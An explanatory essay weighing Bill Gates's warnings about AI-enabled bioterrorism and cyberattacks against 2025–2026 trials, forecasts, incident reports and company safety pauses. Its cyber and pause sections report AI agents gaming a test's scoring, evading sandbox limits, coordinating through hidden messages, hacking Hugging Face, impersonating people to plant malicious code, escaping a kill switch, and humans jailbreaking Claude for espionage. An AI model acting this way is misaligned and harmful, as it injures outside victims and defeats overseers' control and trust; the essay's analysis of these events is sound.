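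A beginner with this model may not get better help than most virologists could give, because an expert wrote each test question, chose the right terms and attached the relevant picture. A beginner whose flask has turned cloudy may not know that this matters, and so may never ask about it. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Beginners would also struggle to notice a wrong answer.

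Some laboratory skills are manual or visual, like keeping a sample sterile or seeing that cells are unhealthy, and people learn them by watching. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models were less helpful, while the group without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

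The same caution applies to experiments done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, describes ten people from subjects like English and philosophy who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience who did longer tasks. Even a very large gain on such work would not show what those people could do in a laboratory.

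Practical skill does not fully explain the results, though, and one detail of the trial suggests that newer models would have helped more. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which beginners were supposed to be unable to learn without a teacher. The participants had much more trouble choosing and assembling the right pieces of DNA, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for this task. These were errors of knowledge, which a better model could correct without the participants becoming more skilled in the lab.

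Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology tools released since the trial make fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Models have also improved at related work. On an unpublished test of designing and predicting RNA sequences, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 people recruited from the leading edge of the American job market in that field. A null result from 2025 therefore cannot show what a beginner could do in late 2026. Finding out would take another trial in a real laboratory, with current models and probably many more participants.

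### What the models of 2026 can do

Anthropic defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher level if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Gates's claim about the bioterrorist is close to the lower level. His argument requires the higher level for a small group to do the work of a state, and probably for a billion deaths.

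As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower level, though it says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 has. It says none of them has reached the higher level. But in its June system card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that this last judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

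That admission is about the best support Gates has from inside the industry. A company has little commercial reason to say that its product would help people build weapons, although Anthropic does benefit from a reputation for candour about risk. But the admission concerns well-resourced attackers using a model without safeguards, which the public does not get, whereas Gates spoke of a lone bioterrorist. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that everybody can currently use Fable, a version with strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

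Most of the tests behind these judgements were not controlled experiments. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards, and then to rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4, which would mean help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The experts rated most of the scenarios as largely feasible, but presumably their own knowledge accounted for some of that feasibility.

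When Anthropic's science fellows tried something similar, reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible. The model's answers were too optimistic, understated practical obstacles until someone challenged them, and included some figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew the subject caught more of these errors, while the others carried them forward. The model therefore seems to help most reliably the people who need it least, which is reassuring about lone amateurs but less so about a biologist with bad intentions.

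A defensive exercise is more favourable to Gates. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

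If that held for weapons, a small group could do without some of the rare experts a state would recruit. But there were only five teams, and all of them used AI, so nobody knows how well the generalists would have done without it. The teams also only produced plans. A state weapons programme needs laboratories, production, testing and people who can keep a secret for years, and the exercise tested none of these.

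Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months before. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". These results would be consistent if the model quickly produces a lot of expert-looking work, much of which would not work in a laboratory.

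Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below the higher level, but he objects that the company has not said which score would have put the model there. He expects that some model will one day bring a sudden change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Gates makes nearly the same objection to the White House's testing scheme. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also revised the definition of the higher level in August. The company may have had good reasons, but a threshold that it sets, measures and can revise is a weak guarantee to anybody else.

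### What forecasters expect

Experiments can show what people can do with AI. Estimating the chance of an epidemic also requires guessing how many people would try to cause one, how many would succeed and how far the disease would spread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate that chance. The generalists included people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

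In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI acquired certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test. Over ten years, these annual risks add up to about 3% and 14%, respectively.

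Mythos 5.1 scores more than twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so AI has quite possibly met that condition, though a top team would do better than an average expert. If it has, the experts would put today's risk at around 1.5% a year unless safeguards lower it, or about a one-in-seven chance of such an epidemic within a decade. They meant this as a serious warning, and a risk that high would justify a good deal of regulation.

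Gates described a danger of a billion deaths on NBC, which is 10,000 times as many as 100,000, and a forecast for the smaller event gives little idea of the risk of the larger one. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic ten times less likely. Then a 1.5% yearly risk of 100,000 deaths implies a yearly risk of a billion deaths of about one in 670,000. If each tenfold increase only halves the likelihood, the risk is about one in 1,100. Both assumptions are invented, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than 600. A disease that spreads well enough to kill 100,000 people may not stop there, which favours the second assumption, but people can also change their behaviour and develop vaccines.

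*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* calculates the risk from lone attackers more explicitly. Its author supposes that AI lets a further 10% of science graduates make a virus of moderate complexity and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the author equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The world has recently seen a disaster on that scale, and a billion deaths would be some 700 times as many.

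Active Site's results suggest that the calculation's ten-point jump is too large for the models of mid-2025. Its central estimate was that AI made success on the three main tasks 1.3 times as likely, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate by about two percentage points. The top of the estimated range would add only about nine. The trial's tasks were also simpler than the real work. But the participants were mostly undergraduates rather than graduates, and the models have improved since.

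The forecasters' estimates may be too high. Before Active Site's results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the main tasks. The actual figures were about 7% and 5%. The forecasters overestimated both what beginners could do and how much AI would help them. This is a single case, but very few other forecasts about AI and biology have been checked against laboratory results.

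### How much safeguards and DNA screening could help

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need DNA, which companies make to order. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The company does not need to know whether the customer used AI, or which model, so screening would also work against someone using a downloaded model, the case where Gates's monitoring proposals are weakest.

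The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* considers this measure together with safeguards on the models. Forecasters predicted the risk if AI enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a known virus. They then supposed that governments required developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and to protect the models against users who try to get around their refusals, and that major economies required DNA companies to screen both customers and orders. With both sets of measures in place, the predicted risk fell almost to the baseline, even in the 50% scenario.

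This is encouraging, and it gives Gates a better argument for legislation than the billion deaths do. If the forecasters are right, most of the added danger can be avoided by means that governments already understand. All the measures in their scenario are legal requirements, which matters because one careful AI company or DNA supplier does not achieve much if the attacker can go to another.

American law does not fully provide either half of the forecasters' remedy. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls DNA screening a major gap because existing rules cover federally funded research and do not bind every private supplier. It also finds that the country has no comprehensive federal system for securing model weights or reviewing models before release, and so depends too much on voluntary restraint.

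The size of the benefit is uncertain because the forecasters were predicting how well these measures would work, and nobody had tried them at that scale. AI may also make screening harder. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that gets past the screeners and would still function, and Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the score is a good indicator of real success and plans to drop the test. Still, the screeners will have to keep improving as the models do. And the measures would only bring the risk back to 0.3% a year, the experts' estimate without any further help from AI.

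### Who thinks Gates overstates the danger

None of these experts was replying to Gates, and few fully agree or disagree with him. The median expert in the forecasting survey thought AI could multiply the risk of a deadly man-made epidemic by five. That expert agrees with Gates that AI raises the risk, and probably that rules are needed. But a 1.5% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths is a much weaker claim than saying that a bioterrorist can kill hundreds of millions today.

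Both positions can be true if the ability exists but hardly anybody is both able and willing to use it. Very few people want to kill at random on that scale, and those who do seldom have the training, money and patience. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. A sceptic could say this proves the work is hard. Gates could answer that the cult lacked good advice, which AI now supplies. Hong and colleagues' results support the sceptic's view about beginners, but their study included nobody like the cult's trained scientists.

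Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 is the closest to Gates's view, but its reviewers say the model seldom has new ideas and needs an expert to catch its mistakes. Creating a new disease worse than smallpox would require the abilities they found missing. On the published evidence, Gates's claim that this can be done today goes too far, but he is probably right that AI is making a biological attack easier for people with some training.

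He could also defend the figure of a billion deaths by arguing that even a small chance of it justifies outside regulation. If the yearly chance were one in 10,000, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, more than twice the number on American roads, and few people think road safety should be left to the car makers. But no experiment or forecast described here shows whether the chance is closer to one in 10,000 or one in ten million, and at one in ten million the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year.

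## Cyberattacks: what incidents and tests show

Gates thinks AI has already made cyberattacks much more dangerous, but he has not said that they could kill a billion people. He gave that number on NBC without naming a weapon. Before the broadcast, Scribner (2026) wrote in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* that Gates would warn of a future in which AI wipes out humanity. In the quotes Scribner gives, Gates neither predicts extinction nor mentions hacking. In Osmonbekov's account, the examples of mass death that Gates gave Ezra Klein were biological.

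Gates has described cyberattacks as a serious harm without giving a death toll. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Gates warns of “turbulent AI era;” OpenAI calls for collective action* (2026), he said in August that he was "stunned" to realise AI had crossed "a massive cyberattack threshold". He argued that even criminals with little skill could now attack companies and governments, that defenders were losing, and that hospitals, banks, water and power were at risk. Most of these claims can be checked against the past year's record. The evidence on whether a cyberattack could kill on the scale he mentioned on NBC is older and mostly unrelated to AI.

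### People who used AI to break in

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the activity to a group that the company believes "with high confidence" was working for the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

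People chose the targets and tricked Claude into ignoring its safeguards. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, which included looking for weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data by its value to a spy. The human operators stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning the victims.

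The known harm was the theft of private data. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot judge how much the theft mattered, and they must mostly rely on the company's account of how much of the work Claude did. Claude also made mistakes, inventing some passwords and presenting public information as secret. The attackers were professionals, so the case is better evidence that AI saves experts labour than that it makes amateurs dangerous.

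Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included espionage by a Russian-aligned group against more than 20 organisations, a workshop in which Chinese undergraduates produced tools for exploiting software flaws, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, wrote in its summary of the findings that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

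That is very close to what Gates said in August, though it probably overstates the case. Undergraduates who can run such a workshop are hardly beginners. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, and only the part it catches. A trial like Active Site's would be better evidence of how much AI helps an unskilled criminal.

In April 2026, before these findings, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos because it judged the model too good at hacking to sell to everybody. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 vetted organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan, controlled access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The restriction was a precaution rather than a response to an attack, so nobody knows how much harm it prevented. No law required it, and a competitor with an equally capable model could have sold it to everybody. The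 restriction also helps only for a limited time. OpenAI wrote in August that other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, would soon match the hacking ability of its own.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

The two most alarming cases of 2026 involved no malicious person. In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each task requires an AI agent to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to leave one another messages, got onto the internet, and began to break into other companies' systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, a widely used online library of AI models and data.

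OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what happened. They counted 1,200 agents that had used the improvised message board, about 700 of which later joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents divided up the work and took instructions from one another. A few refused to join, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

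When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff traced the break-in to the company's own agents, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

The damage was modest for an intrusion that got so far. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI later added that agents had copied some private test data to a public page. It said the agents had also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's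 research clusters.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could pass off their cheating as honest work. Early accounts said they were looking for the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that they had already worked out how to get those within hours of discovering the message board. The agents didn't need to disguise their cheating, because the scoring program OpenAI was using did not check how an agent got its answer.

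The incident supports what Gates says about monitoring, though he was arguing mainly about human misuse. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also failed to act on several earlier signs. One team had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet use in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening.

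Safeguards would also have helped. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Some things are still unclear because OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini points out, and METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July, although the agents had begun leaving messages in May.

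The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered the second case a week after OpenAI's admission, while comparing seven models on simulated computer networks. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving one of the test machines in an unusual way and stopped all the runs within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the records showed that agents had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

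In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

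AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against hacking, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed.

It is hard to establish what the model "believed". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its arguments were bad. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. These results make it harder to excuse the original conduct as a misunderstanding. Models from other companies showed similar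 faults to a lesser degree.

AISI points out that the public cannot get these models in the form it tested, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the organisations Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 also get it without the filters built into its public version.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's faulty set-up had connected them to the internet, so the human error was larger than in the first two cases. Anthropic missed one of the four, from January 2026, when it first searched its records in July, and found it in August while gathering material for METR.

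Gates ranks misuse above loss of control, but in cybersecurity the order is less clear. In 2026, agents broke into real companies although nobody had told them to attack outsiders, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. But all these agents were doing hacking tests with their usual safeguards off, while the spies and criminals in Anthropic's reports were attacking real victims through a commercial product. These break-ins are also evidence about misuse, because a criminal with the same model could have told it to attack the same companies.

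### How well current models can hack

AISI, which regularly tests models' hacking ability, found that Claude Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic restricted in April, was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated takeover of a company's network. According to a summary by daily.dev, an aggregator for programmers, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, completed 22 steps on average, and solved 73% of separate expert-level hacking problems. AISI cautioned that the simulated network was weakly defended, so we can't tell from the score how the model would do against a bank with a good security team.

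The rate of improvement may matter more than any one score. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hacking ability had doubled in six months in its tests. AISI has put the doubling time at about 4.7 months, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that follows AI. AISI usually measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert, so at that rate models would go from one-hour tasks to six-hour tasks in a year. The same site reports that a model has completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as power stations and waterworks. A trend based on a few years of tests could speed up or slow down, though nothing in the July incidents suggests a slowdown.

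ExploitGym gives a rough idea of the models' skill by the summer. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, so at least one model had solved each of the other 700 (78%) at least once. This count is generous, since even one success in fifty tries is enough.

The break-in at Hugging Face is in some ways better evidence than either test, because the target was a real company with its own security staff and the agents used previously unknown flaws. But the agents had advantages that few criminals have, since OpenAI let them reason for far longer than its paying customers can, and hundreds of them shared what they found.

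### What defenders gain

Hugging Face's own AI tools helped detect the attack. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done, which took hours rather than the days it would normally take.

Hugging Face could not use the leading commercial models to investigate the attack. Investigators have to show the model the attacker's commands, and the models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish investigators from criminals. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. This complicates Gates's case. A law that simply required strict refusals would hamper defenders during an emergency, and a ban on publishing capable models would have deprived Hugging Face of the model that worked. Lawmakers could address the first problem by giving verified defenders fuller access,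 much as Anthropic does with Mythos, but they would have to do it before an emergency and include small companies and hospitals as well as Microsoft.

Project Glasswing is the best evidence that AI can prevent attacks. By late August its members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the IEEE ComSoc blog. But a flaw remains dangerous until it is repaired, and hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that they update late or never. In an open letter that month, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies, including Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" before attacks become faster, cheaper and more common. Some signatories sell security products and AI, so they could gain from the alarm, but their view fits the measurements.

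AI may well favour defenders in the long run, since they can search their own software for flaws before releasing it. The next few years are more worrying, because many old flaws remain unrepaired and attackers need only one.

### From a cyberattack to deaths

None of the AI incidents described above is known to have killed anyone. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money, give some idea of what a worse incident might do. When one hits a hospital, staff may lose access to patients' records, test results and scans, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere.

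*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of how ransomware attacks on American hospitals affect deaths. It matched a database of attacks with the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. It then compared how patients fared at hospitals under attack with how patients fared over the same period at hospitals that weren't attacked. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The paper estimates that the attacks led to the deaths of between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

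The true toll is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out younger patients and people who died because an ambulance had further to drive. The estimate is also uncertain, because attacks are few and some patients would have died anyway. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) studied the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England, and found fewer admissions but no significant rise in deaths. Individual cases are rare and hard to prove, but after criminals crippled a London blood-testing company in 2024, King's College Hospital concluded that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death.

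More than half a million people are in US hospitals on a typical day. If attackers disabled every hospital at once, one additional death per hundred patients would mean five or six thousand deaths. The real figure could be several times higher, because no neighbouring hospital could take the patients and new emergencies would keep arriving. It would be one of the worst attacks in history, but the death toll would still be far below a million.

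Power cuts endanger more people, but those caused by cyberattacks have so far been brief. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating the equipment by hand. Accidents and storms give a better idea of what a long blackout does. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the August 2003 blackout, which lasted about a day, caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power in freezing weather.

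*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge, describes a much larger attack, in which hackers destroy 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without electricity, some of them for weeks. In the scenario, deaths rise as safety systems and water pumps fail, but the main result is an economic loss of at least $243 billion. Peter Pry, who had worked for a congressional commission on electromagnetic attacks, gave a more extreme forecast. He told Congress in 2015 that a year-long national blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans, mostly through hunger, disease and social collapse. Few experts accept that figure, which assumes that nobody could get help to the country for a year. Even that many deaths, about 300 million, would be less than a third of the number Gates gave.

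Attacks on water systems are less well documented. In 2021 officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had tried to raise the lye in the town's water to a dangerous level. An operator saw the setting change and reversed it. A former city manager later said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. Treatment plants usually have other checks that would catch such a change. Each plant also serves only its own area, so someone trying to poison people across a wide area would have to succeed at many plants before anyone noticed.

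These precedents may still make people too complacent. Most hackers so far have wanted money or secrets. Criminal gangs gain nothing from killing patients, since deaths attract the police and bring in no ransom, and governments that can attack a power grid fear retaliation. Gates is worried about people who want to kill, and skilled hackers have hardly ever had that aim. If AI supplies the skill, the lack of such attacks in the past is weaker evidence about the future.

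AI could also let a small group attack many places at the same time. To restore power, Ukraine's engineers had to drive to only a limited number of substations, and a hospital under attack can usually send its patients to another hospital nearby. Both remedies fail if everybody needs them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gave some idea of this when it crashed millions of computers around the world. Tully and colleagues (2025) found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals. The fault was accidental and had a known fix, and most of the hospitals recovered quickly. An attacker who wanted lasting damage would look for a fault that was harder to repair.

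Even then, a cyberattack lacks what makes a pandemic so deadly, which is a virus's ability to multiply inside its victims and spread to other people. Malicious software can also copy itself, but it kills only through a physical failure, such as a stopped ventilator or pump, and people can usually disconnect the machine or run it by hand. The deaths come mainly from the loss of a service, and they slow down when the service returns.

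Nuclear war is the only way researchers have described in any detail that a cyberattack could lead to a billion deaths. An intruder might fake a warning of incoming missiles, or break into a country's command system and convince its leaders that an attack was imminent. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, chiefly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Governments keep these systems separate from the internet and have people check the warnings, and none of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 came close to breaching them. The most important precautions against this risk also differ from the ones Gates proposes, because the armed forces are responsible for them rather than the AI companies.

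## How self-regulation has worked in AI companies and older industries

Gates describes an AI industry in which no company wants to slow down first, a problem economists know from other industries. A company pays for all of its safety work but bears only part of the harm if its product causes a disaster, because most of the victims are outside the company and it cannot lose more than it owns. It may also lose customers to rivals that skip the work and release sooner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all affiliated with OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), arguing that competition could push companies to spend too little on safety.

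### Why a careful company can lose

Suppose two companies would each earn 10 if neither did any safety work and nothing went wrong. Safety work costs a company 2. If only one company skips it, that company takes business worth 3 from the other. Each company that skips safety work also causes harm worth 20 on average. It bears 2 of that itself, its rival bears 2 because customers lose trust in AI generally, and the public bears the other 16.

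| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 8, B earns 8, public loses 0 | A earns 3, B earns 11, public loses 16 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 11, B earns 3, public loses 16 | A earns 6, B earns 6, public loses 32 |

If B is careful, A earns 11 by rushing and 8 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 6 by rushing and 3 by being careful. A earns 3 more by rushing in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both rush and earn 6 each, when they would each have earned 8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without either company being wicked, which fits Gates's picture of executives who worry in private and carry on.

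A company's advantage of 3 from rushing is the 2 it saves on safety plus the 3 of business it wins or keeps, minus the 2 of harm it bears. The company doesn't count the 16 that the public loses. A fine of more than 3 would make being careful more profitable than rushing, if the company expected to be fined every time it rushed. If inspectors caught only one case in ten, the fine would have to exceed 30, which is three times what the company earns.

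These numbers are made up, and real companies have other motives. Some of the people who run AI companies want to avoid a catastrophe for its own sake, and a company that expected an accident to ruin it would count more than 2. Companies can resist the pressure in this example, but they give something up when they do.

### When self-regulation can work

Self-regulation is easier with only a few companies, because they can watch one another and respond. Suppose A and B agree to be careful as long as both keep their word. If A cheats, it gains 3 in the first year, but then B starts rushing too and A earns 6 instead of 8 every year afterwards. After two of those years, A has lost more than it gained by cheating. The agreement fails if A can cheat for years without B noticing. It also fails if A thinks the first company to build a much better AI will win the whole market, because A then expects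 no later years in which B could respond.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to police each other. In the example, B loses 2 when A rushes, so B would accept a smaller loss to stop it. To do that, B needs to know what A is doing. Engineers who do the same work are best able to find out, which is why some industries have companies inspect one another. A credible threat of law works like the fine, and it also reaches companies that would never have joined a voluntary scheme.

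AI meets these conditions only in part. A handful of companies train the most capable models, but Chinese developers are only months behind and publish many of their models. The companies share a reputation to some extent, since one break-in by OpenAI's agents led to calls for rules on all of them. But they do not routinely inspect each other, and the threat of federal law was weak for most of 2026.

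### How companies score against their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed checklist based on the commitments to score the 16 companies that had signed by summer 2024, giving credit only for what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero.

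A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well without disclosing it. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise, the company has little to lose by breaking it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. In these, a company names the abilities it would consider dangerous and says what it will do when a model has them. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, 12 had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores are for written plans, so a company with a poor framework could behave well, or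 the reverse.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D-minus. None got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. The institute is a campaign group and probably grades strictly, but its ranking is much like those of other assessors, with a few companies well ahead of the rest. In the example above, the careful companies lose business to less careful ones.

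Publishing a framework is no longer entirely voluntary. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both laws. The company still chooses most of its own rules, but California can now fine it up to $1 million for breaking them, a very small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. The framework applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally, while the most alarming events of 2026 happened during tests and training.

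### The training pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned run until smaller runs gave it more evidence that its safeguards worked.

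OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also adopted a rule that seems like a real constraint. Staff should pause an activity if the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a strong example for defenders of self-regulation, because no law required OpenAI to take these steps and it did not wait for its rivals.

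Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, at first saw no need to follow, arguing that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this pause, too, as a temporary halt to reinforcement learning.

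Anthropic may well have been sincere in August, but it was too confident. Self-regulation has this weakness even without greed, because a company that believes its safeguards work has no reason to stop, and nobody else has the authority to make it recheck them.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model had found a gap in the filter that restricted its internet access, and that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening this kind of barrier. The failure counts against the view Gates gave on NBC a week later, that kill switches mostly address a future problem.

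KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted frontier training after barring internet access during it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the end of the pause to 1 October and describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company stopped work on the day of the September escape, an improvement on July, when it took about a week to discover that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

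Still, OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to start again after each pause, and another model escaped about a month after it announced the first one. An outside inspector might have missed the same gap, but would not have had a stake in launching a product.

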